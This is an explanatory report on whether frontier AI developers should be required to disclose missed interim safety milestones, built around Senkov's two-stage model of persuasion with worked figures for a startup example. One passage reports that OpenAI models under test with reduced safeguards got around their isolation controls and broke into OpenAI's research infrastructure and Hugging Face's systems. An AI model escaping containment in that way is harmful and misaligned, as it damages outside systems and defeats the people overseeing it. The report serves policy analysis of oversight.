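# Mandatory reporting of missed safety milestones in frontier AI development: what the theory of dynamic persuasion predicts

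## Interim safety milestones and the decision to continue

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They build in stages, and after each stage somebody has to decide whether to continue. An interim safety milestone is a safety result or safeguard that the developer should reach by a stated date or before a stated stage of development. Many developers set such milestones in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. When a developer misses a milestone, its staff will usually know before any investor, director or official.

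### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data (pre-training), then has it attempt tasks and rewards it for passing tests (reinforcement learning, or RL). The company's own staff then use the model, often for research into the next one. After that, the developer may release it to chosen partners and finally to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own safeguards. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitors behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse at scale.

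Some models stop before general release. Anthropic put an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview*. It then decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. A single model can also be at two stages at once. Anthropic released a later model as Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk tasks, and as Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

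The stages can pass quickly. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that level on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release two days later. The company did limit access to the strongest cyber functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Outsiders who wanted to object had less than four weeks between the first notice and the release.

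The people who can object to continuing, and the power they have to stop it, change during development. Investors have leverage early, because a training run uses money long before it earns any. They can refuse the next round of funding, but they cannot stop a particular run. A board can order management to halt at any stage, though in practice much of the decision-making happens below board level. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the board and a separate governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the company's risk report in one case, when the decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

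*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes current rules as requiring little disclosure about internal development and use, with most duties starting when a company releases a system to outsiders. Release is an increasingly poor starting point because risks can arise earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that build them, where governance appeared to be absent. The British government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks emerge even earlier, during development. The institute adds that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

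### What counts as a missed milestone

Interim safety milestones come in several forms, and the form affects how easily anyone can tell that a developer has missed one.

The simplest interim safety milestone is a safeguard promised by a certain date. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of such promises, which the company describes as subject to change. For example, Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and to have AI search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or models. If the records do not exist by then, the company has missed the milestone. It is less clear whether a company has missed a milestone when it moves the date before the deadline. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former entries, lists a preliminary study of extreme security practices that was due on 15 May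 2026. On 5 May the company moved the date to 30 September, saying it preferred to spend the resources on other security work. The study was technically not late on 15 May, but anyone who had relied on the original date had as much reason to want to know about the delay as if it had been.

Other milestones are evaluations that a model must pass before the next stage. Until October 2026, Anthropic's roadmap included a goal of auditing any model significantly more capable than its predecessors before releasing it to the public. The goal was looser for internal use, where a company officer could, and usually would, allow a temporary deployment before the audit was complete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes an earlier check that would require a developer to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL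 training run.

A developer may also commit to meeting a security standard before its model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has named in advance as requiring stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the matching safeguards, although Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Such a standard falls due when the model crosses the threshold rather than on a set date, and the developer itself measures whether that has happened.

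A missed milestone is thus something that was due and did not arrive on time, whereas a safety incident is an event in which a system does harm or gets out of control. The best-known incident of 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. A developer can miss milestones for months without having an incident, and can have one even if it has met every milestone.

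Crossing a capability threshold is a fact about what the model can do, not a failure, and it makes certain safeguards due. A product delay is a release or training run that starts later than planned. It may result from a missed milestone, an ordinary engineering problem, or a developer's decision to put safeguards in place first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. An investor who sees only the delay cannot tell what caused it.

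OpenAI's announcements of August 2026 are hard to classify because they combine several kinds of event. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned RL run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security bar. The announcements therefore covered an incident (the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part), a threshold that was probably crossed, and a delay, but it is less clear whether OpenAI had also missed a milestone.

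It seems better to call this a missed milestone, though OpenAI paused the work on finding the gap. The Preparedness Framework already called for sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model, and by OpenAI's own account, many workloads lacked the protection it judged necessary when that level became a realistic prospect. One can argue that OpenAI missed nothing, because it worked out many of the specific controls, such as stronger isolation for code that models write, only after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, and the paused workloads had failed no standard that specific beforehand. But by that reasoning, a developer could never miss a standard that it had left vague.

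### Why the developer knows first, and why it may prefer to go on

Economists describe this kind of relationship as one between an agent and a principal. The agent, here the developer, runs the project and knows how it is going. The principal, here an investor, a board or a regulator, can stop the project by withdrawing money or permission.

In the Astra case, the agent had information before outsiders did. OpenAI based its notice of 7 August on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on a conclusion it had reached the night before. Outsiders could not have run those tests because they did not have the model. Even invited testers have a limited view. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers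 use and govern the models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found little guidance on what specific information developers should give about internal use. The companies also hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, which adds to their advantage. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, connect this expertise with the approach of California's frontier AI law, which leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for government bodies to verify.

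Some principals know more than others. Anthropic gives its board, its trust and its full-time employees the full text of its roadmap, and publishes a redacted version. A director can therefore learn of a missed goal that the redactions hide from shareholders and officials.

Knowing first matters mainly because the two sides want different things. In the standard account of research funding, the agent wants the principal to stop later, either because it enjoys the funds in the meantime or because more time gives it another chance to succeed, while the principal pays for that time. Frontier AI adds a competitive motive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that a company that slowed down alone to put safeguards in place would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. They also relay an admission that the company's earlier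 framework gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Safeguards also use resources every day. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system takes roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity it monitors. Unnamed employees at frontier companies told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. In August, however, OpenAI accepted delays to its own research, which points the other way. The interests of agent and principal therefore overlap a good deal, and differ most clearly over when to stop. Not every principal favors caution, either. An investor who has paid for most of a training run may be as keen as the developer to see it finished, whereas a regulator is responsible for people who would bear the harm without sharing in the profit.

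### Persuasion by a rule fixed in advance

A developer can sway a principal who understands all this, even if the principal discounts what the developer reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a courtroom example.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (which witnesses, which forensic tests) and must by law report its full outcome. With no investigation, the judge always acquits, since innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation would reveal whether the defendant is guilty, so the judge would convict 30% of the time.

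The prosecutor can do better with a worse investigation. Suppose its result is always "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and when the defendant is innocent it is "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and all of them get a "guilty" result. Of the 70 innocent ones, 30 get it too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a defendant with this result is really guilty is

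0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

A judge who thinks the probability of guilt is exactly 50% is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result. The prosecutor never lies, and the judge's beliefs are still correct on average. The judge assigns a 50% probability of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40%, which averages to the original 30%.

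The investigation benefits the prosecutor who designed it but not the judge. If the judge acquitted everybody, 70 verdicts out of 100 would be right. Following the prosecutor's results also gives 70 right verdicts, with 30 guilty defendants convicted and 40 innocent ones acquitted. A developer that designs its own safety evaluation is in a similar position to the prosecutor if it can choose a test that every safe model and some unsafe ones pass.

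In the courtroom, one investigation leads to one verdict about a fact that is already settled. Persuasion becomes dynamic when reports come over time and the fact itself is still changing. A safeguard that does not exist in March may exist by June if funding continues. The principal has to decide repeatedly whether to continue, and the passing of time is itself evidence, because a project with no first result close to its final date will probably not finish. The agent therefore chooses when to report as well as what to report. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, Senkov (2022) analyses such a project, where the agent promises to reveal bad news only if the principal would otherwise refuse to start.

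How far a principal can rely on a developer's report depends on what constrains the developer. Under commitment, the developer binds itself beforehand to an information policy, a rule for what it will tell the principal and when, and must follow it even when the news is bad. With verifiable disclosure, the developer may stay silent but cannot fake the evidence it shows. With cheap talk, it can claim anything without penalty, so the principal must work out whether the developer had any reason to be truthful.

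The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on a commitment to report every result. A judge who suspected the prosecutor of withholding unwelcome results would have less reason to convict on the others. Actual institutions may offer only partial commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models an official report that binds its sender with some probability. Otherwise the sender can choose any message, and the reader cannot tell whether the report was binding. A developer's published safety goals could be read similarly. Suppose one of those goals has come due, the safeguard is not in place, and so far only the company's staff know. When would the developer volunteer that it had missed the milestone?

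## The model: a two-stage project with a private milestone

Senkov finds that the agent promises to report bad news only to a principal who would otherwise refuse to start. This result comes from a model of a simple project with two stages, a steady running cost, one prize at the end and a final date. The running example is a startup that raises venture capital to build a quantum computer. The first stage is a prototype, and the second is the finished machine.

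### The project and the two sides

Time runs from 0 to a final deadline T, which both sides know. Senkov suggests reading T as the date when both sides expect a competitor to release a rival product or win a patent. A project unfinished at T is worth nothing.

While the principal pays, the agent works through the stages in order. Each stage finishes at a Poisson rate λ, so in any short interval Δt it finishes with a probability of about λΔt, however long the agent has already worked on it. A stage therefore takes 1/λ on average. The first stage is the milestone, and only the agent can see whether it is complete.

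The principal pays c per unit of time. It can stop at any moment but cannot restart. It receives a prize v if both stages are complete when it stops, and nothing otherwise. A principal that does not know the project is complete will keep paying for no benefit, so news of completion is valuable to it.

The agent receives the funding c for as long as the principal pays, and so wants the principal to stop as late as possible. If τ is the date on which the principal stops, which depends on chance and on what the agent reports, the two sides expect

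agent's payoff = c·E[τ]

principal's payoff = v·P(both stages complete at τ) − c·E[τ].

At the start, the agent knows no more than the principal about whether the project will finish in time, and it learns more only as the work goes on. All it can offer at time 0 is a promise of future reports. It announces an information policy, which may cover either stage and may include delays, and it must keep to that policy. The principal makes no commitment and decides at each moment whether to keep paying, given what it has heard and what it can infer from silence. If it is indifferent between paying and stopping, it pays.

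Senkov defends the less obvious assumptions with examples from venture finance. The agent can set the terms of reporting because many investors compete for a few capable teams. The principal cannot send its own inspector, either because experts are too scarce or because the agent says a leak would endanger the technology, as the blood-testing company Theranos told its investors. The agent keeps its promise because a contract fixes the form and dates of its reports, and because the legal penalties for faking evidence are prohibitive. Senkov adds that the two sides could also be a lead researcher and the headquarters of the same company. The model depends most on the assumption that the agent will keep its promise, which may not hold for an AI developer.

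One number summarises how attractive the project is to the principal before it starts. This is the cost-benefit ratio

κ = c/(vλ).

A stage takes 1/λ on average, so its average cost is c/λ, and κ is that cost as a fraction of the prize. Two stages cost 2c/λ on average, which exceeds the prize when κ is above 1/2. Such a project loses money on average even if the principal has unlimited time and sees everything.

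### If the agent reports nothing

Suppose that the agent says nothing at all. The principal then knows only how long it has been paying. At time t, the probabilities that zero, one or two stages are complete are

p₀ = exp(−λt)

p₁ = λt·exp(−λt)

p₂ = 1 − exp(−λt) − λt·exp(−λt).

Paying for another short interval Δt costs cΔt. It gains the principal a prize only if exactly one stage is complete and the other finishes during the interval, which has probability p₁·λΔt. (The chance that both stages finish within the interval is negligible.) Paying is worthwhile while v·p₁·λ exceeds c, or in other words while p₁ exceeds κ. The principal therefore stops where

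λt·exp(−λt) = κ.

This equation usually has two solutions, because p₁ starts at zero, rises to a peak of 1/e (about 0.37) at t = 1/λ, and then falls as it becomes more likely that both stages are complete. The earlier solution is the worst time to stop, because the principal has already paid for the unpromising early period and is about to enter the profitable one. The principal stops at the later solution, or at T if that comes first.

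The early losses also determine whether it starts at all. Write y for λt at the date of stopping, so that κ = y·exp(−y). The principal's expected payoff, v·p₂ − c·t, then becomes

v·[1 − exp(−y)·(1 + y + y²)].

This is negative unless y is at least about 1.793, or equivalently κ is at most about 0.298. A principal who will hear nothing therefore starts only if the average cost of a stage is less than about 30% of the prize. With κ = 0.25 and stages that take a year on average, the principal would pay for a little over two years, then stop and find out whether the project had finished.

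The limit of 0.298 applies when T is distant, meaning λT is above 1.793. Senkov assumes this throughout the main analysis. With less time, the principal is harder to persuade and the limit is lower.

### If the principal sees everything

Now suppose that the principal can watch each stage finish. Once both are complete, it stops and takes the prize. If only the first is complete, another interval costs cΔt and brings the prize with probability λΔt, so the principal continues to T as long as κ is below 1. At time t, its expected payoff from this position is

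(v − c/λ)·(1 − exp(−λ(T − t))).

The first factor is the prize minus the average cost of the remaining stage, and the second is the probability that the stage finishes in the time left.

If no stage is complete, the principal is paying c per unit of time for a chance, at rate λ, of reaching that position. The position loses value as T approaches, because a project that completes its first stage late will probably not complete its second. At some point the chance is no longer worth c. Setting the two equal and solving for the date gives

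S_P = T + (1/λ)·log((1 − 2κ)/(1 − κ)).

The logarithm is negative, so S_P falls before T. If κ is 1/3, for instance, S_P is earlier than T by about 0.69 times the average length of a stage. S_P is the interim deadline that the principal would choose for itself. If the first stage is incomplete on that date, the principal gives up. Otherwise, it pays until the project finishes or T arrives.

A fully informed principal starts only if S_P is later than time 0. That requires κ to be below

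(1 − exp(−λT))/(2 − exp(−λT)),

which is always less than 1/2 and approaches 1/2 as T moves further away. This is the full-information limit. If κ lies between 0.298 and this limit, the principal refuses the project when it expects to hear nothing and accepts it when it expects to see everything. Here the agent's promises decide whether the project happens.

### Four kinds of project

Senkov's Proposition 1 gives the agent's best information policy for every value of κ. Besides the full-information limit, it uses a lower boundary that one can call the good-news limit, the highest κ at which the principal will start if the agent promises to report completion and nothing else:

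(exp(λT) − 1 − λT)/(2·exp(λT) − 2 − λT).

| Cost-benefit ratio κ | What the agent promises | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to λT·exp(−λT) | Nothing | Pays until T |
| Above λT·exp(−λT), up to the good-news limit | To report completion of the project, but late | Pays until it hears of completion, or until T |
| Between the good-news limit and the full-information limit | To report completion at once, and to reveal on a fixed date whether the first stage is complete | Stops on that date if the first stage is incomplete; otherwise pays until completion or T |
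| At or above the full-information limit | Nothing | Never starts |

If stages take a year on average and T is three years away, the three boundaries are at about 0.149, 0.457 and 0.487, so the agent promises bad news only in a narrow range.

In the most attractive projects, the principal would pay until T without hearing anything, so the agent has no reason to disclose anything. In somewhat less attractive ones, the agent promises to report good news but still says nothing about the first stage. The principal can therefore pay until T for a project that never reached its milestone, even though the agent knew this all along. The agent agrees to reveal a missed milestone only in a marginal project, which the principal will start only if promised bad news as well as good. If even full information would not make the project worth starting, no promise from the agent can persuade the principal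 to start it.

The principal learns least about the projects it likes best, and it gets an interim deadline only when it was close to refusing the project. If the agent sets the terms, an investor who is enthusiastic from the start therefore has little bargaining power over reports.

### Why the agent would rather promise good news

The principal's money goes to the agent, so the running cost drops out when the two payoffs are added together. In slides for a 2022 economics congress, Senkov reduces the argument to this sum:

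total surplus = v·P(both stages complete at τ).

The agent's payoff is the total surplus minus whatever the principal keeps. The agent therefore wants the project to have the best possible chance of finishing and the principal to keep as little of the proceeds as possible. The participation constraint limits the agent by requiring that the principal expect at least to break even from funding the project.

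News of completion satisfies that constraint without reducing the total surplus. When the agent reports that both stages are complete, the principal stops funding the project, but the prize is already secure, so the report only ends payments that no longer contribute to the project. If an earlier report saves the principal $4 million, it costs the agent exactly $4 million in funding.

To give the principal the same benefit, the agent has to give up more when it reveals a missed milestone than when it reveals a completed one. Suppose that no stage is complete on some date, that the principal would otherwise spend another $10 million on average, and that the remaining chance of success is worth $6 million. If the agent reveals the problem and the principal stops, the principal gains $4 million and the agent loses $10 million. Neither gets the other $6 million, because some of the abandoned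 projects would have finished in time. Providing the same $4 million benefit through good news would cost the agent only $4 million, so bad news costs it two and a half times as much.

The figures are only illustrative, but the order never reverses. Bad news helps the principal only by saving it more funding than the lost chance of success was worth, and the agent loses all of that funding. The interim deadline therefore adds nothing to the total surplus. It is purely a concession to the principal, and the agent gives up more than the principal gains.

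The agent will therefore use good news for as long as that is enough. The most it can offer in this way is to report completion at once. The principal then expects

v·p₂(T) − (c/λ)·(2 − 2·exp(−λT) − λT·exp(−λT)),

where p₂(T) is the probability that both stages finish by T and the second term is the expected cost of paying until completion or T. Setting this to zero gives the good-news limit. Above it, a principal who hears only about completion expects to lose money, because it will spend too much on projects that never finish. It has to have some way out of those.

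The agent could give the principal a chance to stop funding the project before completion either when no stage is complete or when only the first is. Once the first stage is complete, postponing a stop makes both better off, because the principal wants to pay for the second stage, which is worth more than it costs, and the agent wants the funding. The agent's best policy therefore allows an early stop only when the first stage is incomplete.

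The calculation treats every dollar the principal spends as a dollar of benefit to the agent. This is true if the agent is a researcher who diverts the funds, but it is at best an approximation if the agent is a company that spends them on salaries and equipment. Senkov relaxes this assumption in an extension.

### How late the agent reports good news

When the promise of good news is more than the principal needs, the agent keeps the surplus by reporting late. Senkov describes a simple policy that does this. The agent says nothing until a chosen date S*, then reports whether the project is complete. If it is not, the agent reports completion as soon as it happens.

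The agent picks S* so that the principal's expected payoff is the same as it would be with no reports. If κ is below 0.298, the principal would have started without reports and stopped at the date derived above. The agent sets S* later than that date, and the principal keeps paying beyond it, despite having heard nothing, because it expects a definite answer soon enough to justify the extra cost. If κ is above 0.298, the principal would not have started without reports, so the agent must set S* early enough to raise the principal's expected payoff to zero. The less attractive the project, the earlier S* must be, until at the good-news limit the agent reports completion immediately from the start.

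The reports after S* are necessary because the principal can change its mind at any time. Suppose that the agent answered once, on S*, and then fell silent. A principal who heard "not yet" would suspect after a while that the project had finished in the meantime, and would be tempted to stop without waiting for T. With continuing reports, silence after S* means that the project is definitely unfinished. The principal then has to consider only whether zero stages or one stage is complete, and the probability of one,

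λt/(1 + λt),

rises as time passes. Silence makes the principal more willing to go on paying. It is correct to reason this way, given what the agent promised, and yet silence is also all that it would hear from a project stuck at the first stage.

Other policies serve the agent equally well. For example, it can report each completion after a delay that shrinks over time. Senkov works out a version for κ up to 0.298 in which the agent begins reporting on the date when the principal would have stopped by itself. From then on, the delay shrinks at the rate that keeps the principal indifferent between paying and stopping. Senkov suggests that an agent could explain such a delay by saying that it needs time to check its data again.

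To prove that these policies are the best available, Senkov first ignores most of the dates when the principal might quit. In this easier problem, the principal's willingness to pay matters only at the start, or only up to the date when it would have stopped without reports. The agent does best when total surplus is at its maximum and the principal gets only its no-report payoff. Senkov then shows that the policy built around S* achieves both and gives the principal a reason to continue at every later date, so it also solves the full problem.

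### Why the deadline is a fixed, public date

In a marginal project, the agent reports completion immediately and also uses an interim deadline. If it delayed the good news, it would have to compensate with an earlier deadline, and it would lose more from the earlier deadline than it would gain from the delay.

The choice of date comes down to one expression. Call the interim deadline S. Rearranging Senkov's formulas, the principal's expected payoff as a fraction of the prize is

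(1 − 2κ)·(1 − exp(−λS)) − (1 − κ)·exp(−λT)·λS.

The first term is the profit the principal would expect if there were no final deadline, which is the profit on a two-stage project multiplied by the probability that the first stage finishes by S. The second term is the profit it loses because T may arrive before the second stage finishes.

As S moves later, the first term grows more and more slowly, while the second grows at a constant rate. The payoff therefore rises until S_P, the principal's preferred date, then falls and eventually returns to zero. The agent chooses the date when it reaches zero, which is the latest date at which the principal is still willing to start.

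A later deadline benefits the agent in two ways. The first stage is more likely to be complete by then, so the principal stops funding less often. And when the principal does stop, less time remains before T, so the agent loses less funding. Only the participation constraint limits how late the deadline can be, so the agent chooses the latest deadline that satisfies it.

Senkov also allows the agent to draw the deadline at random and keep the result to itself, so that the principal knows only the odds. The agent does worse this way than by announcing a fixed date, even though the principal may be unsure whether a check has already taken place. Because the principal's payoff rises quickly at first and then bends downwards, the principal prefers a certain deadline in year two to an even chance of year one or year three. The agent's expected loss of funding bends the opposite way, so it prefers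 the certain date too. Fixing the average date and announcing it leaves the principal slightly better off than the agent needs it to be, so the agent can move the date later still.

The agent has exactly one best policy for a marginal project, but many equally good ones for a more attractive project. The deadline the agent announces is informative, and the principal is right to stop if the milestone has not been reached by then. But the deadline is later than S_P, so the principal pays for a period in which it would already have stopped had it known that the first stage was incomplete. On average, the cost of this period cancels out everything the principal stood to gain from the project.

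Both dates move earlier as κ rises. At the good-news limit, the agent's deadline equals T, where it has no effect. As the project becomes less attractive, the agent has to concede more, and its deadline moves closer to the one the principal prefers. The two deadlines meet at the full-information limit, where the project is no longer worth starting.

The interim deadline also requires a final deadline. If T is infinitely far away, the second term in the principal's payoff disappears and the rest rises with S for any κ below 1/2, so the principal never wants to give up. The principal learns nothing about the next year from a year without a completed first stage, because in the model a stage is as likely to finish after a long wait as after a short one, and no final deadline makes the delay matter. A promise to reveal a missing milestone therefore has no value to the principal, and the agent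 promises only news of completion. In the first version of the paper, Senkov names a hard final deadline and a sufficiently high cost-benefit ratio as the two conditions for an interim deadline to appear.

In the model, a missed milestone is bad news only because time is running out. It does not reveal that the team is weak or the idea unsound, because both sides know λ from the start and it never changes.

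### Profit shares, funding benefits and discounting

So far the agent has cared only about funding. Real founders usually own part of what they build, and many want it to succeed for its own sake. In Proposition 4, Senkov checks whether such an agent would be more forthcoming by making three changes to the model together. The principal receives only a share α of the prize, and the agent gets the rest. The agent gains β for each dollar the principal spends, where β can be zero for an agent that cares only about success. Both sides discount future money at a common rate r.

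The basic pattern still holds. When κ is below a threshold, the agent recommends stopping only after the project is complete, and above that threshold it also sets an interim deadline for the first stage. Owning part of the prize does not make the agent more willing to reveal a missed milestone, because continuing never harms the agent. More time brings it more funding, a better chance of success, or both, and the principal bears the cost. Even an agent that cares only about success would rather try again at the principal's expense than reveal the missed milestone and stop early.

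The comparison of costs also carries over. Ignoring discounting, good news that gives the principal an extra dollar costs the agent β dollars of benefit. Bad news that does the same costs the agent more than β dollars, because it loses funding worth more than a dollar to the principal and its share of any success the project would still have had.

Profit sharing changes which projects are marginal. The principal pays the full cost but gets only part of the prize, so the project is worth less to it, and the limit on κ falls in proportion to α. (The printed formula has α in the denominator, but solving the equation from which Senkov derives it puts α in the numerator.) A founder who keeps a larger share of the profit may therefore have to promise to report bad news about a project that an investor with full ownership would have funded in return for reports of good news alone.

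Proposition 4 is less specific than the results for the basic model. It shows that the agent sets an interim deadline for unattractive projects but not for attractive ones. It does not restate that the deadline is a single certain date, or that the agent sets it as late as the principal will tolerate.

### Versions of the paper

The paper has appeared in three main versions. The first, an August 2022 working paper at the Prague economics institute CERGE-EI, contains only the basic model, with limited commitment by the agent left for further research in the conclusion. A January 2023 revision added Proposition 4. The most recent full version is a chapter of Senkov's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (Senkov, 2023). It restates the agent's problem as a choice of when to recommend that the principal continue or stop, and splits the old Proposition 1 between two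 new ones, but reaches the same four cases.

The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. EconPapers, an index of economics research, still listed it only as a working paper in December 2025, and CitEc's citation profile, *Maxim Senkov*, lists no citations of it. However, a committee and two outside referees reviewed the dissertation. The results are unusually easy to check for a paper of this kind, since the boundaries and the principal's preferred deadline follow from a few lines of algebra. Senkov does not use data to test whether the model describes how investors and startups behave.

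### What differs from "Beeps" and "Moving the Goalposts"

Senkov builds on two earlier models of persuasion over time and describes how the new one differs. The closer one is *Moving the Goalposts* (2020), by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Martin Szydlowski. In both it and Senkov's model, one side wants the other to keep up a burdensome effort for as long as possible, the reward comes as a single sum at the end, and the main difficulty is getting the other side to begin. One policy in the 2020 paper, called "leading on", reveals only that the task is complete. Senkov's agent does much the same when it promises good news about an attractive project.

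The models differ in what the informed side knows. In Ely and Szydlowski's model, the hidden fact is the difficulty of the task, which chance determines before work starts. The informed side can therefore encourage the other by disclosing something about the difficulty at the outset, and the policy that gives the paper its title relies on such a disclosure. Senkov's agent has nothing to disclose at the outset, because everyone knows that no stage is complete. The hidden fact is the project's progress, which occurs only as the principal funds the work. When good news is not enough, the agent has to promise a report on something that has not happened yet, which is why the model has an interim deadline.

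Ely's *Beeps* (2017) is less closely related to Senkov's model. In *Beeps*, the person the sender wants to persuade chooses an action and receives a payoff at every moment. Senkov's principal makes one irreversible decision to stop and receives a single payoff, which is why the agent has to persuade it before the project begins. Both models use delay. Ely's sender can wait for a time after an event before sending the signal, or "beep", that announces it, and Senkov compares this with the agent reporting a finished project late.

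## What changes when the investor or regulator sets the reporting date

So far the agent has set the terms of reporting, but an investor with more bargaining power could set them instead, or a regulator could impose them by law. To see how much difference this would make, suppose that the quantum-computing startup's finished machine is worth $100 million to the investor, that each stage takes a year on average (λ = 1), and that both sides expect a rival product in three years (T = 3). The cost-benefit ratio κ is then the yearly running cost divided by $100 million, so a project that costs $40 million a year has κ = 0.40. The figures for this startup are calculated from Senkov's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

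### The startup's own terms

For this startup, the boundaries between the four kinds of project fall at yearly costs of $14.9 million, $45.7 million and $48.7 million. It promises to reveal a missed milestone only if its yearly cost is between the last two, a range $3 million wide. This range narrows as the rival's arrival gets further away. It runs from $40.7 million to $46.4 million if the rival is two years away instead of three, and from $49.1 million to $49.8 million if the rival is five years away. As T grows without limit, both ends approach $50 million. A startup that costs $45 million a year would promise to reveal bad news if the rival were two years away, but not if it were three years away.

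The first example is a startup that costs $47 million a year, which is inside the range when T is three years. The investor would like to check for a prototype after 0.82 years, or about ten months, but the startup sets the check at 1.95 years, the latest date the investor will accept. The later date cuts the chance that the investor finds no prototype and therefore stops from 44% to 14%.

A startup that costs $40 million a year does not need a check. After 1.43 years (about 17 months), it starts reporting whether the project is complete, but it never reports a missed milestone. The investor expects to spend $80.1 million for an 80% chance of the $100 million prize, and so only breaks even.

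Once these reports begin, the investor also learns something when none arrives. Just before 1.43 years, the investor puts the chances that zero, one or two stages are complete at 24%, 34% and 42%. If no report of completion then arrives, the chance that exactly one stage is complete rises from 34% to 59%. But the chance that the startup has reached the milestone falls from 76% to 59%, because the investor can now rule out that both stages are complete. If there is still no report, this chance then rises as λt/(1 + λt) and reaches 75% at three years. A quarter of the projects still unfinished by then have no prototype, and an investor who has funded one for all three years still doesn't know whether it has one.

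### A reporting law inside the model

Senkov notes that the full-information case is also what would happen if the investor could set the terms of reporting. A legal duty to report can be treated the same way, if the reports are honest and the startup works at the same pace as before. The duty would need to cover only the two facts the investor acts on: whether the machine is complete, and whether there is a prototype on the date when the investor would want to give up without one.

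Such a law would change how long the funding lasts and who gains from the project, but not which projects start. A startup that costs less than $48.7 million a year gets its funding either way, because the agent already promises as much as it has to. The table gives the investor's expected profit in millions of dollars on the startup's own terms, under a law that requires only a prompt report of completion, and under a law that also requires a report on the milestone at the investor's preferred date.

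| Yearly cost | Startup's own terms | Prompt report of completion | Milestone report as well | Date of milestone report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 2.88 years |
| $25 million | 9.6 | 36.3 | 36.6 | 2.59 years |
| $40 million | 0 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 1.90 years |
| $47 million | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.82 years |

Most of the investor's gain comes from good news. At $40 million a year, the full duty is worth $11.3 million to the investor (0.113 of the prize), with $10.0 million from hearing immediately about completion and only $1.3 million from hearing about a missed milestone. At $10 million a year, the milestone report is worth about $30,000. Startups would keep quiet about a missed milestone mostly in projects where the investor loses little by not knowing. This weakens the case for a mandate meant only to protect investors, but the calculation leaves out harm to anyone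 else.

The two kinds of report also differ in what they cost the startup. At $40 million a year, prompt news of completion transfers $10.0 million from the startup to the investor and leaves the chance of success at 80%. Adding the milestone report costs the startup another $5.8 million, of which the investor gains only $1.3 million. The other $4.5 million is lost because some projects are abandoned, which lowers the chance of success to 76%.

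The loss is much greater in a marginal project. At $47 million a year, moving the check from 1.95 to 0.82 years cuts the chance of success from 76% to 52%. The investor's expected profit rises from zero to $1.2 million, while the startup loses $25.3 million of expected funding.

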